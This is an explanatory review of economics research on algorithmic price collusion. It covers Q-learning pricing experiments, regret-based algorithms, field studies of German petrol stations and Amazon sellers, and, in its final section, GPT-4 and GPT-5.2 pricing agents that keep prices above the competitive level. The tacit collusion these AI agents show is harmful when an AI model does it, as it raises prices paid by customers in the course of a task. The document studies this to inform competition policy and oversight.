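If buyers always chose the cheaper product, a seller that undercut its rival by a penny would take the whole market. Calvano and colleagues use logit demand instead, under which buyers shift gradually towards the cheaper product. With their parameters, seller 1's share of potential buyers is

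*A*/(*A* + *B* + 1), where *A* = e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) and *B* = e^(4(2 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The 4 measures how sensitive buyers are to price. Seller 1's profit is its share times (*p*₁ − 1).

If both sellers charge 1.78, each sells to 41% of potential buyers and earns 0.32. If seller 1 cuts its price to 1.58, its share rises to 61% and its profit to 0.35, while seller 2 keeps 27% of buyers and earns 0.21.

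The competitive price, at which neither seller gains if it alone changes its price, is about 1.47 and gives each a profit of 0.22. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.92 and gives each 0.34. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both sellers earn more when both charge high prices, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the other.

Profit gain measures where the sellers' average profit lies between these two levels:

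profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit gain is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. An average profit of 0.32 is a profit gain of about 0.85.

### How Q-learning works

The programs use Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every price it can charge. Calvano and colleagues allowed 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table has 225 rows (15 × 15) and 3,375 cells.

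Each cell holds an estimate of the seller's total profit, now and in the future, if it charges that price in that situation and chooses the best prices afterwards. The discount factor is 0.95. After each round, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + 0.95 × highest estimate in the next row).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the program gives to the latest round. In the main experiment it was 0.15. Suppose a program's estimate for cutting its price is 6.40. It tries the cut and earns 0.35, but the rival responds with a low price, and the highest estimate in the row for this new situation is only 6.00. The new estimate is

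0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.00) ≈ 6.35.

The program now rates the price cut slightly lower than before, even though the cut raised profit in that round. In this way a program can learn, without any model of its rival, that price cuts lead to lower profit later. It treats the rival's last price as another fact about the market.

A program that always chose the price with the highest estimate would never discover whether other prices were better. The programs therefore explore by sometimes choosing a price at random. The probability of doing so after *t* rounds is e^(−β*t*), and β was 0.000004 in the main experiment. It falls from 100% at the start to 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

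Under certain conditions, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best prices eventually in a market that stays the same, but not when the rival is learning too, because the market then keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues stopped a session when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions reached this point, after between about 400,000 and several million rounds, depending on the amount of exploration.

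### High prices, and why they are not enough

Across 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, the average profit gain was 0.85. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price. In 28% of sessions both programs settled on the same constant price, and in 37% they settled on different constant prices. In the rest, prices cycled, mostly between two pairs of prices.

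Programs might set high prices without colluding, because they have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 experiment in which Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had Q-learning programs choose how much to produce. The programs produced less than in the competitive equilibrium, which raises prices. But the effect was even larger for programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. The threat of later punishment could not have deterred these programs from producing more.

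For this reason, many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on a scheme of reward and punishment. Calvano and colleagues adopt the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, which requires that the scheme give firms an incentive to keep prices above the competitive level. A seller will probably replace a program that merely misses chances to make money, and prices will then fall, but it has no such reason to replace a program that colludes.

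### The punishment test

Calvano and colleagues tested directly whether the programs punished price cuts. Once both programs had settled on a price, they forced one to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow the strategies they had learned. The table shows a typical case in which both had settled on 1.78. The prices are averages over the sessions that ended at that price, and the profits follow from the demand formula.

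| | Forced seller's price | Rival's price | Forced seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| Round of the cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| Next round | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.25 |

The forced seller gains 0.03 in the first round and loses 0.07 in the second. Prices then climb back, and in most sessions the punishment ends after five to seven rounds. The cut lowers the forced seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4%. Across all starting prices, such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

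When the forced price cut was small, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. This makes sense as punishment and is hard to explain as prices mechanically returning to their old level. Harsher punishments were also correlated with higher profits across different settings of α and β (correlation 0.76).

Calvano and colleagues also checked what happens when punishment is useless or impossible. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so that later profits counted for little, the profit gain fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from the coarse price grid. Programs without memory, which cannot react to a price cut, also priced almost competitively. So the same learning method finds roughly the competitive price when collusion cannot work.

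The programs never learned to defect forever after a single defection. Both explored at random, so an accidental defection would soon have ended cooperation under that rule. They therefore learned to return to cooperation after a defection.

### Could it still be a failure to learn?

In some later studies, high prices did come from poor learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reports that Abada and Lambin (2020) used a different kind of learning algorithm. Their programs had too little memory to make threats, yet charged high prices if they could explore only a little. With enough exploration, prices became competitive.

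Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe two other ways this can happen. Hansen and colleagues (2021) studied identical programs that make no random choices. Two such programs always try the same price at the same time, so neither learns what happens when it undercuts the other. Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) studied programs that, like Q-learning, update their estimate only for the price they charged. The two programs' experiments can then become correlated, which also leads to high prices.

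Calvano and colleagues reply that their programs were close to doing the best they could. For each session, the researchers calculated the most profitable strategy against the rival's final strategy and compared it with what the program did. In about half of the sessions of the main experiment, both programs were responding optimally to each other. On average, a program lost only 0.2% of its profit by not responding perfectly, so a smarter program could have earned hardly anything extra by undercutting.

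This is good evidence for the main experiment but not for every version of it. When a seller entered and left the market at random, both programs responded optimally in less than 10% of sessions, and cutting prices would often have raised profits. Some of the high prices in that version probably come from incomplete learning. Even in the main experiment, the programs rarely responded optimally in all 225 situations, some of which hardly ever arise.

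### Slow learning

The most practical objection is that learning takes too long. At a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle. Amazon updates prices about every 15 minutes (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*). At that pace, learning would take about 24 years, and for much of that time the programs would charge real customers random prices.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train programs in a simulation before using them. A whole session takes a few seconds of computing time. However, a program trained this way has learned to collude with the program it trained against, and may face a different rival in the real market.

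To test how much of this learning carries over to new partners, they re-paired the trained programs and switched off exploration. The average profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what the programs had learned applied only to their old partners. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took. Luo and colleagues put the recovery at around 40,000 rounds, which would still take about 14 months if prices changed every 15 minutes.

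Q-learning is also slow because it updates one cell at a time. Methods that update many similar situations at once could learn faster. Calvano and colleagues avoided them because they involve many arbitrary design choices, which make the results harder to interpret. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how quickly a modern program could learn to collude.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, since collusion would be of little concern if it appeared only at a few carefully chosen settings. The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 throughout. They then kept the settings of the main experiment and changed the market.

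| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost halved | 0.76 |
| Moderate random changes in demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

Some of these drops occurred because both learning and colluding became harder. With four sellers, for example, each program's table has more than 750,000 cells, but the amount of exploration was the same. With three sellers, more exploration raised the profit gain from 0.64 to about 0.75.

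The timing of price changes also matters less than one might expect. In Timo Klein's 2021 version, the sellers take turns, so each price stays fixed while the rival responds to it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report that he obtained similar results, including punishment. Calvano and colleagues are wary of such models because a seller that cannot change its price for a while is committed to it, which may make coordination easier, and because real pricing software can change prices very quickly. Their own game has no such commitment, so the result does not depend on it.

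Calvano and colleagues tested these variations one at a time, but a real market may have several sellers, different costs and unstable demand all at once.

### Identical programs on both sides

In all these experiments, both sellers used the same learning method with the same settings. Real competitors choose their software separately, each trying to maximize its own profit. If a seller can earn more with a program that exploits colluders, collusion may not last.

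Luo and colleagues studied this choice. They trained 1,000 Q-learning programs in pairs and sorted them by how well they colluded with their training partner and how well they resisted an opponent built to exploit them. A seller then chose one of ten options, each combining a type of program with a learning rate. The types included programs that started with random strategies. The seller's program then played against one it had not trained with. The researchers calculated which pairs of choices were Nash equilibria after 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

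When both sellers had costs of 1, in one equilibrium they both chose programs that colluded well but were easy to exploit, and gave them a high learning rate so that they could adapt quickly. Their profit gain was about 0.70. In another equilibrium, the sellers randomised among three options and the profit gain was about 0.50. So collusion can arise within months between programs that have not trained together, even if each seller chooses its software in its own interest. Pairs that had trained together had profit gains above 0.80 and barely adapted. Luo and colleagues suggest that this lack of adaptation could help investigators spot programs whose owners had coordinated beforehand.

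Small changes weakened collusion. There was less of it when the programs had only a month, and when sellers could choose programs with more pessimistic starting estimates, which one can read as a belief that the rival will probably not cooperate. When both sellers had costs of 0.8 instead of 1, in one equilibrium both chose programs from the least collusive group.

Unequal costs made the biggest difference. *Algorithmic collusion*, a critical review from 2021, had already doubted that price signals alone could lead sellers that differ to agree, since they may want different things from the agreement. But Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 0.76 even when one seller's cost was half the other's. Luo and colleagues found that collusion broke down with a much smaller cost gap (1 versus 0.8) once each seller could choose its program.

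How the programs shared the profit may explain this disagreement. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the seller with higher costs gained more from collusion, relative to what it would have earned under competition. The low-cost seller could not respond by switching programs. When the later study allowed this, the low-cost seller chose a program that priced competitively and hardly adapted, and the high-cost seller's best response was a program that was hard to exploit.

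The later study covers only two sellers, each of whom knows the other's cost, and a short list of options. It also tests other learning methods and a few language models. Each had at least one collusive equilibrium when costs were equal, but both sellers used the same method in these equilibria. When the researchers matched Q-learning against another method, UCB, Q-learning programs that started with random strategies could be the best response to most of the UCB options. UCB therefore looks like a weak choice for a seller whose rivals can pick a different method. Luo and colleagues leave fuller tests of different methods against each other to future work, so their study only partly answers the objection about identical programs.

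Luo and colleagues also looked for credible threats, meaning punishments that would still be in the punishing seller's interest when the time came to carry them out. They found none among their trained pairs. This does not contradict the punishment test, because a rival that learns by trial and error avoids whatever has cost it money, whether or not the punishment was in the punisher's interest. Like the driver who has thrown away the steering wheel, a program that punishes automatically is committed, even when punishing is against its interest.

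### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that even if collusion requires threats, banning pricing programs that can make them would not guarantee low prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* brought their result to a wider audience in October 2025.

Their main model is simpler than the one above. Two sellers choose prices between 0 and 1, production is free, and a fixed number of buyers all go to the cheaper seller. The monopoly price is 1. With 100 possible prices, the competitive price is at most 0.02.

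Seller 1 uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. A seller has regret if, given its rival's prices, it would have earned more over a long run of rounds by charging one fixed price throughout. It has swap regret if it would have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another, for instance by charging 0.50 each time it charged 0.60. A no-swap-regret algorithm guarantees that the average regret per round, of either kind, shrinks towards zero.

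These algorithms seem harmless. In 2024, Jason Hartline and two students showed that prices end up competitive if both sellers use them. Chassang and Ortner reached a similar result in 2023.

Seller 2 is even simpler and draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round. It does not respond to seller 1's prices, so it cannot threaten or punish. Suppose its price exceeds *p* with probability 0.37/*p* for any *p* between 0.37 and 1, where 0.37 is 1/e rounded. It then charges the maximum price of 1 in 37% of rounds. The table shows what seller 1 can expect from different prices.

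| Seller 1's price | Probability that seller 2 charges more | Seller 1's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Seller 1 earns the same at all these prices, because a higher price exactly makes up for the lost sales. If seller 2 charges the highest prices very slightly more often, seller 1's best price is just below 1, and its algorithm will learn to charge that.

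Seller 1 then sells in the 37% of rounds in which seller 2 charges 1, and earns about 0.37 per round. Seller 2 charges less than seller 1 in the other 63%, sells at an average price of 0.58, and also earns about 0.37 per round. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to 0. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same profits numerically for grids of up to 200 prices.

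Neither seller can do noticeably better by changing its algorithm. Seller 1 already charges the best price against seller 2's distribution. If seller 2 charged 0.97 every time to undercut seller 1's usual price, seller 1's algorithm would learn to undercut 0.97, and seller 2 would lose its customers. A theorem by Deng and colleagues (2019) shows that against a no-swap-regret algorithm, no strategy does better in the long run than the best fixed distribution. The two algorithms are therefore, to a close approximation, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each seller picks an algorithm.

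Seller 2 doesn't need to find exactly the right distribution. If it chooses every price between 0 and 1 with equal probability, seller 1 does best by charging 0.50. Seller 1 then earns 0.25, seller 2 earns 0.125, and buyers pay 0.375 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove more generally that if seller 1 uses any no-regret algorithm and seller 2 uses any strategy that earns it at least as much as this random pricing, the average price stays above some fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however fine the price grid.

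The proof guarantees a fraction of only about 1%, so the general theorem is much weaker than the example with a price of 0.74. The main model also has just two sellers, and its buyers never leave without buying when prices are high. The results extend to a form of logit demand, but only if buyers are sensitive enough to price differences, and still with a fixed number of buyers. The results refute the idea that high prices must come either from threats or from a failure to optimise, but they do not show that sellers in real markets behave this way.

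### What the punishment test can miss

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market, something they cannot do with a human manager. Such a test would have exposed the collusion in the researchers' own experiment.

A test for punishment would find none in the example above. If investigators forced seller 1 to cut its price, seller 2 would keep drawing its prices from the same distribution. If they forced seller 2 to cut its price for one round, seller 1 would barely react, because one round hardly changes the long record from which its algorithm learns. So although punishment is evidence of collusion in the economists' sense, its absence doesn't show that prices are competitive. To show that, a regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which is hard in a real market where costs and demand are uncertain.

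Punishment may also be harder to recognise outside the laboratory, because a seller may lower its price in response to a rival's undercutting or to a fall in its own costs. Calvano and colleagues did not include lasting changes in a single firm's costs or demand. They note that such changes might make it difficult for the programs themselves to tell whether a rival is undercutting them to gain sales or has cut its price for an innocent reason.

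Hartline told Quanta Magazine that regulators should instead allow only no-swap-regret algorithms, and he and his students have devised a way to check for this property without reading the code. In the example, seller 1 would pass. Seller 2 would fail because it earned only 0.37 per round, when it could have earned about 0.97 by always undercutting seller 1's actual prices.

Hartline does not regard the example, in which buyers pay 0.74, as collusion. He says collusion is "a two-way thing" that either party must be able to refuse, and Seller 1 has only used an algorithm that Hartline would recommend. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues think the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to change to cover such cases.

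A rule against regret would also apply to sellers who are merely bad at setting prices. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the result, told the magazine that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has not been illegal in the past. Hartline accepts that his rule would not prevent every bad outcome when a permitted algorithm competes with a person.

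## Pricing software at petrol stations and online shops

In a real market, outsiders cannot inspect a firm's pricing program, force it to cut a price or look up the competitive price, so economists have to infer how the program behaves from the prices the firm charges. The best-known attempt is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations.

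Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a public authority, and apps and navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers. These reports give researchers unusually detailed data but also let pricing software detect a rival's price cut almost at once. According to trade publications, software that learns from data became widely available to German stations in mid-2017. The researchers had prices for about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018, so they could compare the periods before and after the software became widely available.

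### Inferring which stations use the software

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In their working paper of January 2021, they tracked the number of price changes per day, their average size, and the time taken to respond to a rival. For each measure, they compared the station's behaviour before and after every week and picked the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other.

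By this test, 3,323 stations, about a fifth, were adopters. More than half of them changed in the spring or summer of 2017. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from an average of six a day to nine, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54.

The journal version uses a slightly different test, which two of the researchers describe in a summary, Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. This test drops the size of price changes and adds how strongly a station responds to crude oil prices and to local weather. About 20% of stations pass.

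Both tests probably mislabel some stations. If two of a station's habits changed at unrelated, random times during the three years, the changes would still fall within four weeks of each other about 5% of the time. The cluster of breaks in mid-2017 suggests that many of the labels are right, although another market-wide change that summer could have produced a similar cluster.

### Why adoption is not random

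Stations that adopted the software were in denser areas and had more competitors. They may also have had better managers, or bought the software because their local market was changing. The software therefore might not be the cause of a difference in margins between adopters and other stations. When the researchers compared the two groups directly, adjusting only for what they could observe, they found almost no effect.

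They then used instrumental variables, a method that requires something that affects whether a station adopts but is otherwise unrelated to its margins. They chose the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted. A brand's headquarters can offer its stations training, technical support and subsidies, but it does not base national decisions on conditions at one station. When this share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's chance of having adopted rose by about 6.5 points.

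This approach works only if the brand affects margins solely through the software. A brand that promoted the software while also telling its stations to charge more would produce the same pattern. As a check, the researchers replaced the brand's share with the quality of local broadband, which the software needs, and found similar but somewhat larger effects. They also tried the adoption share of an unrelated brand, which should have no effect, and found none.

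### Margins with and without rivals

A station's margin is the pump price minus tax and the wholesale cost of the fuel, and it averaged 8.3 cents per litre. The researchers treated each postcode as a market, so a local monopoly is the only station in its postcode. The table compares the working paper with the journal version, for which it uses the percentages that Clark and Ershov give.

| Effect of adoption on margins | Working paper, 2021 | Journal version |
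|---|---|---|
| All adopters | +9% | About +15% |
| Local monopolies | No significant change | No increase |
| Small markets where only some stations adopt | No significant change | No increase |
| Small markets where all stations adopt | +38% | Almost +40% |

"Small markets" means two stations in the working paper and two or three in the journal version. The last figure is not entirely settled, because *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2024 MSI notice of a talk by Ershov, gives 30%.

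The comparison with monopolies is meant to separate weaker competition from better pricing. Software that predicts demand or tracks wholesale costs more accurately should help a station whether or not it has rivals, so if only stations with rivals gain, the software has probably changed how they compete. But the working paper's estimates are too imprecise to show this on their own. Margins rose by 0.9 cents at stations with rivals and 0.3 cents at monopolies, but the 95% confidence interval for monopolies is about −0.7 to 1.3 cents, so they may have gained just as much. Monopolies also lowered their highest prices by about 1.2 cents, which may have benefited some drivers.

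The evidence from two-station markets is stronger. Margins rose by 3.2 cents when both stations adopted pricing software and did not rise when only one did. But both adopted it in only about 100 of roughly 1,300 such markets, and the confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents. The broadband check does not work here because two stations in the same postcode have the same local internet.

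### Why the delay matters

In two-station markets, margins rose gradually after both stations adopted pricing software. In the working paper, they were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Only the last increase is statistically significant at the 95% level.

The delay helps distinguish between explanations. If the programs charged high prices because they had not yet learned to compete, margins should have started high and then fallen. If the software simply forecast demand better, margins should have risen soon after stations installed it. One would expect a slow rise if the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable, as the programs in the simulated market did.

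The change in the stations' behaviour fits this. After both stations adopted the software, the probability that one followed the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points and kept rising. They became no more likely to follow a price increase. In markets without the software, the station that was usually more expensive undercut its rival on about 10% of days, but this practically stopped where both stations had adopted it.

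People can also be slow to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Assad and colleagues note that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to raise their prices. Station owners may have watched the software match every cut and then raised their own minimum prices, so the delay does not show whether the software or its owner was learning. The researchers could also observe few markets for more than a year after both stations adopted the software. The interval around the 3.9-cent estimate runs from about 0.4 to 7.4 cents.

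### Raising a price so that the rival will follow

On Amazon, many independent sellers offer the same product and use software that adjusts their prices in response to rivals' prices. Leon Musolff studied these sellers in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. Automation at first made competition fiercer. Sellers who started using such a tool cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%.

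The companies that supply the tools responded with "resetting" rules. These regularly raise a seller's price to encourage its competitors to raise theirs, and Musolff finds that this works.

In a simple example, two sellers each pay $10 for a product and take turns setting a price. After each turn, one customer buys from the cheaper seller. If each seller always undercuts the other by $1 but never charges less than $10, their prices soon fall to $10 and neither makes a profit.

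Now suppose seller 2 never charges less than $14 and returns to $20 whenever undercutting seller 1 would take its price below $14. Seller 2 charges $20, seller 1 charges $19, seller 2 charges $18, and so on until seller 1 charges $13. Seller 2 returns to $20 and the cycle repeats. Over the eight turns of a cycle, seller 1 earns $27, seller 2 earns $18 and customers pay $15.63 on average. Seller 2 loses a sale each time it resets, but it still earns far more than in the price war.

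Seller 1 could do better by stopping at $14, which seller 2 won't undercut. It would then keep every customer and earn $32 in eight turns. A rule that can only undercut will never stop there. Musolff argues that letting simple algorithms set prices can support tacit collusion because it limits what sellers can do. His online appendix proves a related result for an undercutting rule that faces a rule whose prices cycle. This pairing has many equilibria, all with the same prices and payoffs.

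In this example, a person at a software company designed the rule that keeps prices up. The rule does not learn, and a seller only has to switch it on. The average customer may still be better off than before automation, depending on how many sellers use resetting rules and how many only undercut.

### How a faster seller can raise prices

Large online retailers also differ in how often they can change their prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that such differences can raise prices without collusion. They collected hourly prices for allergy drugs and similar products from five large retailers. Some changed prices about once a week and others several times an hour, and the faster ones appeared to use automatic rules based on their rivals' prices.

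A rule that always undercuts a rival may not make prices fall. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* explains that a retailer that leaves such a rule to a computer commits itself to following it, so its rival knows in advance how the retailer will respond to any price.

Suppose two shops sell similar packs of an allergy drug, which for simplicity cost them nothing. Each shop sells 30 packs a day, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, the competitive price is $10 and each earns $200 a day. The monopoly price is $15, at which each earns $225 a day.

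Now suppose shop 1 sets its price once a week, while shop 2 can respond within the hour and has programmed its computer to charge $2 less than shop 1. The table shows what happens at different prices.

| Shop 1's price | Shop 2's price | Shop 1's profit | Shop 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8 | $180 | $192 |
| $12 | $10 | $192 | $220 |
| $14 | $12 | $196 | $240 |
| $16 | $14 | $192 | $252 |

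Shop 1 does best by charging $14. A $1 price cut would normally win it two extra sales, but shop 2's automatic cut reduces that to one, so shop 1 has less reason to compete on price. Both prices end up above the competitive level, and the shops' average profit is 72% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. $2 is also the best fixed discount for shop 2.

This is not collusion in the usual sense. Shop 1 charges $14 only because that is its best response, and it earns less than the $200 it would earn if neither shop had a rule. The shops have no understanding, so Shop 2 isn't punishing Shop 1 for breaking one.

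Shop 2's gain depends on keeping to the rule. Once shop 1 has charged $14, shop 2 could earn $242 by charging $11, slightly more than the $240 it gets from following the rule. If shop 1 expected shop 2 to break the rule whenever that was more profitable, it would charge only about $10.71, and shop 2 would respond with about $10.18 and earn $207. In this example, speed alone raises prices a little, and most of the increase comes from the commitment to the rule.

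The example also predicts that the faster shop will be cheaper, as Brown and MacKay observed in the first version of their study, from 2019. In their model, mergers also raise prices more when sellers use simple pricing algorithms. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, point out that the features responsible for these higher prices are already standard at retailers such as Amazon and Walmart. Preventing sellers from colluding would therefore not remove this kind of harm.

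Assad and colleagues checked whether the same mechanism could explain the higher margins in Germany. If it did, prices should have risen most where only one of two rival stations had the software. But a station's margins did not change significantly when only its rival adopted the software. The mechanism seems to fit online drug sales better than petrol sales.

### What the prices leave open

Assad and colleagues do not know which algorithm any station used, because the makers keep their methods and customer lists secret. The researchers chose which behaviours to track partly from the advertising of a2i Systems, a Danish software company. A German trade magazine had reported that a2i's product was available to stations in Germany, but the company told the researchers that it had never been active there.

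It would help to know whether neighbouring stations bought their pricing software from the same supplier, because the two cases call for different remedies. Two separate programs might learn to avoid undercutting each other, whereas a shared supplier might coordinate its customers' prices, as tenants have accused the makers of rent-setting software of doing. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that stations use.

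The prices also do not show whether the software learned. a2i's published description of its algorithm mentions neural networks but not the deliberate price experiments that Q-learning relies on. In 1990, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that sellers who only learn from their rivals' past prices, and then choose the best price for the moment, cannot reach a collusive equilibrium. But a fixed instruction to match every price cut within five minutes could discourage undercutting without any learning.

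Researchers also cannot run the punishment test on a real station. A station that follows a rival's price cut may be punishing the rival, competing for the rival's customers, or reacting to the same fall in demand. Stations followed cuts more often but did not follow increases more often. This makes a common cause less likely, because changes in cost or demand should move prices in both directions.

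For the same reason, a higher margin does not prove collusion. Software that is better at tracking rivals would help only stations that have rivals, so it could produce a difference between monopolies and other stations even if nobody colluded. But this explanation is harder to reconcile with the finding that margins did not rise where only one of the competing stations adopted the software. Together, the German results make weaker competition the most likely explanation, but they do not show that the programs learned to collude by themselves.

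### Studies from 2025

More recent work suggests that the effect on prices depends on what else the software controls. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studies sellers on Amazon, who compete for advertising slots as well as on price. If their programs learn to stop outbidding one another for advertising, the sellers' costs fall, and the sellers may charge less than they would under ordinary competition.

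According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, prices rise above the competitive level when shoppers compare products more. Berman gives electronics as an example of a product that people compare, while advertising matters more for toothpaste. Zhao and Berman inferred which sellers used algorithms from how closely their prices moved with others', so their study has the same identification problem as the petrol study.

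People may also refuse to leave prices to a program. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm that colludes when it plays against itself. Many did, but there was only limited evidence that this led to collusion. Participants often overrode the algorithm or deliberately undercut its prices, which discouraged others from using it. The researchers suggest that the real risk may be higher, since firms would be keener to adopt an algorithm they believed was collusive and profitable. Petrol station owners may also interfere less than the participants did. One software company says that 80% to 90% of them keep its default settings.

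## Language models as pricing agents

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, but a language model can set prices straight away, because its training text already covers markets, competitors and price wars, and its owner can instruct it in plain English. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models collude in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning. They have since tested newer models, and note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic recently adopted pricing tools built on generative AI.

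### GPT-4 on both sides of the market

In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds and could not message each other. As in the Q-learning market, each unit cost 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. In some runs the researchers multiplied all amounts by 3.2 or 10, in case the model treated $2 differently from $20. The prices below are on the original scale.

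Each round, an agent received its cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of the last 100 rounds with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. The agent was not told how demand worked or that its rival was a computer. The model has no memory between rounds, so the agent also wrote two notes, one with plans and one with insights, and received them in the next round. In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs with these notes and in 6 of 12 without them. The researchers chose GPT-4 because none of the other four models they tried found that price.

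The researchers compared two prompts that both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different pricing strategies. One, here called the profit prompt, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, here called the undercutting prompt, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

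Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. With the profit prompt, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds for three other versions, with profits per 100 potential buyers.

| | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0 |
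| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt, early profits preferred | 1.69 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 | 1 |

If sellers changed prices every 15 minutes, 300 rounds would take about three days, compared with 24 years for Q-learning. The results also held when demand varied randomly and when one seller had a better product. GPT-5.2, released two years after the first experiments, still priced well above the competitive level, though its profits were lower than GPT-4's with either prompt.

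The two prompts seem to have had different effects because their wording changed what the agents focused on, not because one contained more information. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials. A seller who wrote the profit prompt would have had no reason to expect its wording to have this effect.

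### Fear of a price war

The researchers examined the agents' plans to find out why the agents kept prices high. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. An automatic comparison of meanings classed 221 of these as expressing a wish to avoid one, and about 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

What a model writes may not be the real reason for what it does, so the researchers also changed the agent's notes and measured the effect on its prices. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a warning against price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. In 3,024 such trials, the price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. In another 4,032 trials, plans that favoured undercutting lowered the average price by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both experiments, so the erasure cannot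 explain both the rise and the fall.

The warning raised prices by 0.058 with the undercutting prompt but by only 0.020 with the profit prompt. This suggests that the profit prompt had already made the agents wary of price wars, even when they didn't mention price wars. The warning's average effect was less than a tenth of the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The effect might build up over many rounds, but the experiment shows only that fear of a price war is one cause of high prices.

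The agents may also have overestimated how strongly their rivals would retaliate. When one seller's price was 10 cents lower, its rival's price in the next round was about 1 cent lower with the profit prompt and about 0.2 cents lower with the undercutting prompt. In the punishment test, by contrast, Q-learning programs responded to a 20-cent cut with a 24-cent cut.

Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with reward and punishment, but punishment this mild would leave undercutting profitable. Even if a seller cut its price permanently, its rival's price would eventually fall by only about a fifth as much. After that response, a seller that had cut its price from 1.78 to 1.58 would earn about 0.34 a round per potential buyer, up from 0.32. These estimates average the responses to price changes that happened to occur, so they may miss a stronger response to a rare deep cut.

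When one seller used the profit prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less than its rival and earned more.

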